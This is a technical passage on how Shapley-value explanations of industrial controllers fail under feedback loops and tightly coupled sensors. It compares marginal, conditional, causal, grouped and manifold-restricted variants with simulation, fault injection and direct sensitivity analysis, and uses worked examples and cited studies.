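Heskes and colleagues describe mutual influence as the equilibrium of a dynamic process in which the variables affect one another, which resembles a plant with feedback. However, their sampling rule treats setting a reading as equivalent to observing it, and in a control loop the two can have opposite effects.

A small calculation with the cooling valve shows the problem. Let T be the reactor's deviation from its usual temperature and c the valve's extra opening. An unmeasured disturbance d warms the reactor, and each unit of valve opening cools it by one degree, so T = d − c. The controller sets c = 4T, so T = d/5 and c = 4d/5. If d is 5, the reactor is 1 degree too hot and the valve is open 4 units more than usual.

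Suppose a second controller takes T and c as inputs but sets the speed of a ventilation fan using only T, so that u = T. To find the valve's share of the credit for u = 1, we need the expected temperature when the valve is disconnected from its controller and held at 4. The disturbance averages zero, so the expected temperature is −4 degrees, a value that none of the assumptions available to the user gives.

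| Assumption | Expected T with the valve set to 4 | Attribution of T | Attribution of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature drives valve | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Valve drives temperature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Common cause | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual influence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual loop | −4 | 3 | −2 |

The records contain only states in which an open valve goes with a hot reactor, so any rule that estimates the valve's effect from them gets the sign wrong. With the correct equations, the valve's attribution is −2, because opening it cools the reactor. But this calculation runs the fan controller on a reactor 4 degrees too cold with its cooling valve wide open, which never happens while the loop is working. Even a perfect causal model of the loop can therefore bring back impossible inputs, and if the fan controller were a neural network, its output on them could be arbitrary.

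The errors are different in a recycle stream. Many plants separate unreacted material from a reactor's product and send it back to the inlet, so the inlet and outlet affect each other. Let m be the deviation in an impurity entering the reactor and o the deviation leaving it. The reactor destroys a fifth of the impurity, so o = 0.8m. The inlet receives f from the fresh feed and half of o from the recycle, so m = f + 0.5o. If an engineer observes o = 1, m must be 1.25. If the engineer instead treats the outlet stream to hold o at 1, while f stays at its average of zero, m is 0.5. For this treatment, the mutual-influence rule gives 1.25 instead of 0.5, and an order in which the inlet drives the outlet gives 0.

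An engineer who doesn't know the arrows in the causal graph could try to learn them from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with a causal discovery algorithm, then draws each missing input given its causes in the learned graph. It also scales the attributions by the estimated strength of the causal links.

Feedback can mislead the discovery step. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) studied systems in which a variable reacts to a lasting disturbance and then returns to its old value. They show that causal discovery can produce misleading arrows from such a system's equilibrium data, and suggest that this may explain some of the disagreements between discovered and accepted graphs in cell biology. They didn't study plant controllers, but many plant control loops behave this way. A controller with integral action keeps moving its valve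 until the error is zero. In steady-state records, a warmer feed then goes with a wider valve opening and an unchanged reactor temperature. An algorithm could infer that the feed affects the valve but not the reactor temperature, although the valve responds only because the temperature changed first.

Recent Shapley methods that use causal graphs still tend to exclude cycles. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assigns credit to the arrows of a graph instead of its variables, but the graph must have no cycles. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes a method that finds which causal mechanism changed when a variable's average shifts, but it also needs a correct graph without cycles.

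Some methods outside the Shapley family allow loops. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) describes a way to find the variable where an abnormal event began without knowing the graph. The method assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise, and that a strong disturbance spreads by the same equations as in normal running. It multiplies the abnormal readings by the inverse covariance matrix of normal data, after which only the disturbed variable and its direct causes can stand out. It then discards variables whose readings look normal, which removes any direct cause that the disturbance didn't reach.

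Without loops, the method leaves exactly one candidate if the event had one origin. With loops, the candidates can also include the origin's direct causes that lie on a loop with it. In the cooling example, the temperature and the valve are direct causes of each other, so the method couldn't distinguish a disturbance to the reactor from a sticking valve. Schkoda and Janzing tested the method on simulated data and on real data from biology and cloud computing. The inverse covariance matrix is also the quantity that becomes unstable with near-duplicate sensors.

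### One hidden state behind many sensors

Causal Shapley values still use impossible states for the most tightly coupled sensors, even when the causal structure is correct. Two thermometers on the same vessel agree because they share a common cause, the vessel's temperature, which the controller can't read directly. The sampling rule therefore draws the missing reading without using the known one, and controller S gets the marginal result of 3 and −2.

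A user could instead declare that the two thermometers influence each other, which gives each 0.5 and avoids the impossible states. But this is false, since warming the tip of one thermometer with a hand wouldn't warm the other. The result is a conditional Shapley value, with all the weaknesses those values have for duplicate sensors.

Most sensor readings are effects of the physical quantities they measure. The temperature at the top of a column may influence the temperature at the bottom, but one reading doesn't influence another, except through a controller that acts on it. To say that x1 drives x2, we have to let each reading stand for the physical quantity it measures. This assumption fails when a sensor drifts. If the first thermometer reads half a degree too high, the second temperature won't follow, so the causal arrow from x1 to x2 gives the wrong prediction in a case that an instrument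 engineer would ask about.

Hidden causes can also link different groups. The sampling rule treats all correlation between an earlier group and a later one as the earlier group's influence on the later one. Suppose x1 measures the temperature in a reactor, x2 measures the temperature in a vessel downstream, and an unmeasured change in the feed heats both. An engineer who places x1 first would get attributions for S of 0.75 to x1 and 0.25 to x2. If the reactor does not itself affect the downstream vessel, the correct causal attributions are 3 and −2.

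Treating each group as having either a common cause or mutual influence is also too coarse for many parts of a plant. In a reactor, two duplicate thermometers and a cooling valve form a loop, so no one-way order separates the valve from the thermometers. But if all three go into one group, a common cause fits the two thermometers, while something closer to mutual influence fits the valve. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that even with a complete causal graph, records of normal running may not be enough to calculate the effect of every possible intervention.

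### Unrolling the loop in time

Loops disappear from the causal graph if we treat each reading at each moment as a separate variable. The temperature at 10:00 affects the valve at 10:01, which affects the temperature at 10:02, and no arrow points backwards in time. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) uses this kind of graph, with both immediate and delayed effects, but its explanations don't use Shapley values.

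Unrolling works only if the plant records values often enough. If a flow controller settles within two seconds but the plant stores one value a minute, the loop runs many times between records, so values from the same minute still depend on each other in a cycle. Unrolling also adds inputs: ten minutes of history would turn the grinding machine's 22 readings into 220, and successive values of the same reading are often strongly correlated.

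The choice of Shapley value then determines which moment is credited with the controller's action. In the one-temperature plant from the discussion of steady states, the controller is u = −0.8x(t). If it receives the last three readings and all three are 4, its action is −3.2. Successive readings have a correlation of 0.9 without control, but only 0.1 under good control.

| Method and records | Two minutes ago | One minute ago | Now |
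|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, either set of records | 0 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Causal, no control | −0.86 | −1.01 | −1.33 |
| Asymmetric, no control | −2.59 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Asymmetric, good control | −0.03 | −0.29 | −2.88 |

The formula uses only the present reading, but with records from a period without control, asymmetric values give 81% of the credit to the oldest reading, because it comes first and already predicts most of the action. With records from good control, the oldest reading gets 1%. The causal arrows are the same in both cases, but the controller has changed how strongly one reading affects the next.

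Frye, Rowat and Feige found the same concentration in a network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain signals. Their asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 of 178 time steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten over the whole second. They consider this an advantage because it shows that the later steps add little to the network's accuracy. It would probably be less useful to an operator who wants to know which recent reading moved a valve.

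*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) treats credit for an unused older reading as an error, because an engineer who drew a graph from the attributions would include an arrow from a reading the model doesn't use. The paper claims that both marginal and conditional Shapley values can give such credit. This is true only of conditional values, because marginal values always give zero to an input the model doesn't use.

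Unrolling doesn't remove impossible states either. Many plant controllers respond to how fast a reading is changing as well as to its level. Suppose the controller is u = −0.8x(t) − 2[x(t) − x(t−1)], and the last two readings are both 4. The temperature isn't changing, so the second term is zero and the action is again −3.2. Records from the period without control give the following attributions.

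| Method | Previous reading | Present reading |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 8 | −11.2 |
| Causal | 2.96 | −6.16 |
| Conditional | −0.64 | −2.56 |
| Asymmetric | −2.08 | −1.12 |

When the causal calculation sets the present reading to 4, the previous reading stays at its average of 0, because setting an effect does not change its cause. The controller then responds to a rise of 4 degrees in one minute, with an average action of −11.2. Starting from 0, this plant's noise would produce such a rise about once in 30,000 minutes. Causal values are less extreme than marginal ones because setting the previous reading also changes the present one. But they still give the previous reading a large positive attribution for preventing a response to a jump that did not occur.

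## What can be done when sensors are too tightly coupled to separate?

When two sensors always agree, a plant's records can't show which one the controller relies on, and no Shapley variant can either. An engineer can report a single attribution for the pair, or look for evidence in a simulator or in the controller's equations.

### Treating coupled sensors as one input

The simplest option is to treat coupled sensors as a single player in the Shapley calculation. Their readings are then either all known or all missing, so the calculation never combines today's reading from one of them with an old reading from another. In the two-temperature plant, the pair is the only player. The average action is 1 when the pair is missing and 2 when it is known, so the pair gets an attribution of 1. The result is the same for controllers P, Q, R and S, and for marginal, conditional, causal and asymmetric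 values, because these variants differ only when some readings are known and others are missing.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the idea to any number of groups. They keep the Shapley formula and replace inputs with groups:

φ_G = Σ [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ],

where g is the number of groups, T runs over every set of groups that does not contain G, and |T| is the number of groups in T. This also shortens the calculation. If an engineer sorts the grinding machine's 22 inputs into five groups, there are 32 coalitions instead of 4.2 million.

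Users can group inputs by meaning, such as all the instruments on one vessel, or use a clustering algorithm to group strongly correlated inputs. Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for this choice and that comparing several groupings may help.

A group's attribution doesn't always equal the sum of its members' attributions. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Suppose instead that three thermometers always match. Conditional Shapley values give each a third of the credit. If an engineer groups only the first two, the group and the third thermometer each get half, so the third looks more important than before. A group should therefore include all the duplicates.

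Grouping also does not remove the coupling between groups. If a coolant flow follows the two temperatures, marginal sampling can still combine a hot vessel with the flow from a cold one. groupShapley avoids this by using conditional averages, but estimating a missing flow from two near-duplicate thermometers is as unstable as before. Estimating the flow from the thermometers' average instead would remove most of the instability.

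The main drawback of grouping is lost detail. The pair gets an attribution of 1 for both controller P, which ignores the second thermometer, and controller R, which subtracts twice its reading. A technician can't use that number to decide which thermometer to disconnect. Jullum and colleagues show a similar loss in a model that predicts car insurance claims. For a single mother of four, the "personal information" group raised the predicted risk most, which they find unsurprising given her 27-mile drive to work and two children who drive. But the group contains 13 inputs, including income and education, so its attribution can't show that her commute and the children who drive were responsible.

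### Grouping on a water treatment testbed

In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) tested grouping on SWaT, the water treatment testbed that Fung and colleagues also used. They trained a neural network to classify each ten-second window of data as normal or under attack. Each window contained 690 numbers from 44 sensors and actuators, because each on/off or multi-position signal took up several columns.

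They explained the network with ordinary KernelSHAP and with their own method, ShaTS. KernelSHAP gave each of the 690 numbers an attribution, which they then summed for each sensor. ShaTS grouped each sensor's numbers before the calculation, which left 44 groups to receive attributions. For each attack, they took the component with the largest average share of the attribution as the method's answer.

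The network detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS picked an attacked component in 14 of the 21 and ordinary SHAP in 6, though their attack-by-attack results give 13 and 5. ShaTS picked the right stage of the plant, out of six, in 19 attacks and SHAP in 8. In the labels below, P is a pump, MV is a valve, the other prefixes are sensors, and the first digit is the stage.

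| Attack | Attacked | ShaTS's top component | SHAP's top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | LIT301 | LIT301 (48%) | P206 (8%) |
| 8 | DPIT301 | DPIT301 (51%) | DPIT301 (5%) |
| 17 | MV303 | MV301 (41%) | P101 (10%) |
| 19 | AIT504 | AIT504 (92%) | AIT201 (18%) |
| 30 | LIT101, P101, MV201 | P102 (92%) | P102 (11%) |
| 34 | P101 | P101 (9%) | FIT101 (8%) |

ShaTS gives more concentrated answers, but a large percentage doesn't make an answer reliable. In attack 30, it gave 92% to a pump the attackers had not manipulated, and in attack 34, its correct answer received 9%.

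Sampling noise may explain much of the difference between the methods. KernelSHAP estimated 690 attributions from 3,428 coalitions, while ShaTS could use up to 880 coalitions for each of its 44 attributions. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing impossible states.

Many impossible states also remained. ShaTS fills in missing groups from 500 stored windows without using the known readings, so it can combine one sensor's window with another's from a different time. Grouping by sensor keeps readings consistent only within each sensor's own window. Franco de la Peña and colleagues also tried grouping by second, to find when an attack began or ended. This keeps the sensors consistent with one another within each second, but a tank level can jump from one second to the next.

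Another option is to keep the sensors separate and estimate the effects of pairs. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula with one term for each component and one for each pair. On SWaT attacks that manipulated several components, the method ranked the attacked components 15% of the way down the list on average, compared with 19% for SHAP. Only eight such attacks were detected, and SHAP did better over all attacks, at 29% compared with 34%.

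The pairwise method can still create impossible states because it adds random noise to each input separately, but it keeps them fairly close to real ones. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the inputs are standardised, this noise makes two thermometers differ by about 0.32, while thermometers with a correlation of 0.99 normally differ by about 0.14.

### Rejecting impossible states

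Software could also check the states that SHAP generates and reject any that the plant could not produce. For a tank, this check can be a mass balance. The software compares inflow minus outflow with the rate at which the stored volume changes, and rejects the state if the mismatch is larger than the meters' errors could explain. Where no simple balance applies, the software can estimate from the records how common similar states are, and reject the state if that frequency is below a threshold.

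Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, build this check into the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ],

where Z is the set of acceptable states. The software sets the known readings, generates the missing ones as before, discards any state outside Z, and averages the controller's actions over the rest. Z can contain all states above a chosen density, or the densest region that holds a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9%.

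The method guarantees some stability. If two controllers' actions never differ by more than δ inside Z, their values of v(S) can't differ by more than δ either, so no attribution can differ by more than 2δ. The controllers' actions outside Z don't affect the attributions.

In the two-temperature plant, Z contains only (0,0) and (2,2). When x1 is set to 2, the check rejects (2,0) and keeps (2,2), so v(x1) is 2. All four controllers then get attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as their conditional values. The check removes S's misleading −2, but it also gives an attribution of 0.5 to the thermometer that P doesn't read.

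This bias grows as the sensors become more tightly coupled. Suppose both readings follow a standard normal distribution, the plant is at (2,2), and the check rejects any state whose readings differ by more than three standard deviations of their usual difference. The table shows how much of the total attribution of 2 goes to the thermometer that P does not use.

| Correlation | Marginal | After rejection | Conditional | States kept when only x2 is known |
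|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 5% |

To pass the check, x1 must be close to the known x2, so knowing x2 reveals x1 much as it does in a conditional calculation. The last column also shows a practical problem, which is that at a correlation of 0.99, only about five of a hundred background rows pass the check and can be averaged.

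Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy. They tested it on a model that used only one of two inputs, which had a correlation of 0.85. Without rejection, the input the model used always ranked first. The unused input ranked first for 4% of 500 points with rejection, and for more than 30% with conditional values. When they changed the model's output outside the realistic region, the unused input ranked first for more than half the points without rejection, but for only about 10% with it.

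They also tested a deliberately biased classifier on records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier used only race for realistic inputs and only two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. Rejection correctly ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. But they used the same region Z to build the deceptive classifier and to reject states, so the rejection boundary exactly matched the boundary where the classifier changed its behaviour. An engineer would have to estimate that boundary.

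A density threshold can also discard rare but real states. If start-ups make up 0.5% of a year's records, a region that holds the densest 99% could exclude all of them. The method also requires that the state being explained lies inside Z and that every coalition leaves some acceptable states. A plant with a drifting thermometer, or one that has just moved to a new grade, may fail both conditions.

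The software could flag suspicious states instead of rejecting them, and calculate the attributions with and without them. The attributions stay at 0.5 and 0.5 for Q but change from 3 and −2 to 0.5 and 0.5 for S, so the engineer can tell that S's first pair depends on impossible states. But the engineer would see the same warning sign for R, so flagging can't show whether a controller really subtracts one reading from the other.

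### Changing a cause in a simulator

An engineer can avoid impossible states by using a simulator to change a physical cause that can vary independently, such as the feed rate, instead of changing a sensor reading directly. The plant model calculates the resulting readings, and the engineer compares the controller's actions before and after the change. TalkToAgent does something similar when a user proposes different pump voltages.

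Suppose the feed rate determines both temperatures in the two-temperature plant, with (0,0) at the low rate and (2,2) at the high rate. If the engineer lowers the simulated feed rate from high to low, all four controllers reduce their action from 2 to 0. The engineer can therefore attribute 2 units of the action to the high feed rate without dividing them between the thermometers.

Simulation also handles feedback well. In the earlier example of a disturbed reactor with a cooling valve and a fan, even correct causal Shapley values required running the fan controller on an impossible state. If an engineer instead removes the disturbance in a simulation and leaves the loop running, the temperature and valve return to normal and the fan speed falls from 1 to 0. This attributes the entire change in fan speed to the disturbance, and the fan controller receives only states the plant can reach.

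If several causes have changed, the Shapley formula can divide the change in the controller's action among them. This takes one simulation for each coalition, or subset of the causes, so five causes require 32 simulations. The causes must be able to vary separately. Feed rate and air temperature usually can, but air temperature and cooling-water temperature both rise on a hot afternoon.

The answer also depends on when the engineer compares the actions. In the one-temperature plant under good control, a sudden disturbance of 4 degrees changes the action by −3.2 in the first minute and by only −0.32 in the next. The answer also depends on the accuracy of the plant model. If engineers designed an MPC and built the simulator from the same faulty equations, the MPC's predictions will match the simulator but not the plant.

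Simulated causes can't show which thermometer a controller relies on, because the thermometers still move together.

### Injecting sensor faults

An engineer can find out which sensor matters by simulating a fault in one sensor and leaving the others unchanged. Common faults include a constant error, a slow drift and a reading stuck at an old value. These faults can produce combinations such as (2,0) in a running plant, so it is useful to know how the controller responds to them.

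Suppose the plant is at (2,2) and one thermometer is stuck at 0.

| Controller | Normal action | Action if x1 is stuck at 0 | Action if x2 is stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 11 |

This test distinguishes all four controllers, which neither marginal nor conditional values can do. It runs the controller on the same two states that distorted SHAP's explanation of S. In this test, the 11 is a warning about a stuck thermometer, whereas SHAP averaged it into the explanation of an ordinary action.

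An engineer should test a range of fault sizes, because S responds to small drifts exactly as Q does.

The table shows only the controller's first response. In a real plant, the wrong action would then change the readings. Suppose the thermometer in the one-temperature plant with good control begins to read 1 degree too high. The controller's first action is −0.8. After the plant settles, the vessel is 0.89 degrees too cold, but the thermometer reads only 0.11 degrees above the target and the action is −0.09. An engineer who looked only at the final action would conclude that the fault hardly mattered, so the test should also record the true temperature.

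If the plant has software that detects and replaces faulty readings, the engineer should inject the fault before that software. Otherwise the test may give the controller errors that it would never receive in operation.

### Reading the controller directly

The equations of an MPC can show how it uses each sensor, even if the sensors always agree in the records. Suppose an MPC receives a temperature deviation x and chooses a coolant flow u between 0 and 3 to minimise

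(x − u)² + 0.25u².

The first term penalises the deviation that remains after cooling, and the second penalises coolant use. Without the limits, the best flow is 0.8x, so the action's sensitivity to x, meaning the change in flow per unit change in x, is 0.8. If x is a weighted average of two thermometer readings, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the sensitivities to those readings are 0.64 and 0.16.

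At x = 5, the formula gives a flow of 4, but the valve can deliver only 3. The upper limit is then an active constraint, meaning that it determines the action. The sensitivity to both thermometers is zero until x falls below 3.75. For an operator, "the coolant valve is at its limit" is a better explanation than any division of credit between the thermometers. The optimisation also gives a multiplier for the active limit. Here it is 2.5, so a small increase in the limit would reduce the penalty by about 2.5 times that increase.

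Larger MPCs have too many equations to solve by hand, but software can calculate the sensitivities by implicit differentiation, as Darm and colleagues did for the grinding machine. For a neural network, the gradient at the current state serves the same purpose.

Sensitivities apply only to small changes, so they would not show how S responds to a stuck thermometer. They also don't explain why the current action differs from the usual one.

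If a controller is too complicated to inspect, engineers can replace it with a readable one or build a readable one that imitates it. Saulières counts 54 works that train a readable policy from the start and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an existing policy. Half of the surrogates are decision trees. A linear model tree is a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch. For example, it can use one formula for coolant flow below 80 °C and another above it.

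A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the original controller. High fidelity on operating records can be misleading when sensors are coupled. The rule "set the action to 2 if x1 is above 1, otherwise to 0" matches all four controllers perfectly on the two recorded states. It uses only x1, but the same rule with x2 instead would match them just as well.

Adding simulated faults to the test helps, but a few are not enough. A linear model tree can reproduce S exactly at the four states (0,0), (0,2), (2,0) and (2,2) by using u = 1 + 0.5x1 when x2 is above 1, and u = 5.5x1 otherwise. But at (2, 0.9), the tree gives 11 and S gives 2.45. Running the plant with a readable controller avoids this problem because the controller itself is the explanation.

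### How analysts judged eight Shapley variants

Even a correct explanation may not help its reader. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants in a study of 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 judgments while reviewing cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

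For each case, the screen showed a model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The explanations differed only in the Shapley variant used, and some cases had none. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the average explanation (for clarity) or from no explanation (for confidence and accuracy).

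| Variant | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

The fully independent variant draws each missing input separately, so it creates even more impossible combinations than marginal sampling. Participants nevertheless rated it the clearest of the eight, though its small lead over the marginal and conditional variants could be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that people may find an explanation easier to follow when it describes only the model.

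None of the eight variants reliably improved accuracy. Conditional values raised the odds of higher confidence by 58% but barely changed accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. However, the accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The conditional explanations were also less exact than the others. To save time, the researchers used a trained network to estimate all the attributions. The network identified the most important input correctly in 63% of conditional cases, compared with 82% for the fully independent variant.

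These results may not carry over to a control room, where operators follow the same plant for hours and can see how it responds. But they show that engineers shouldn't use operators' ratings of clarity or confidence as evidence that attributions are correct. A plant trial would need to include some wrong recommendations and count how often operators accept them with and without an explanation.

Conditional values would give each of ten matched thermometers the same attribution, so four identical bars could fill an operator's chart like the one in the study. Grouping the thermometers would replace those bars with a single bar for the temperature and leave room for other causes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not test grouped attributions, and they left out causal and manifold-restricted values as too slow or too dependent on assumptions for their setting.
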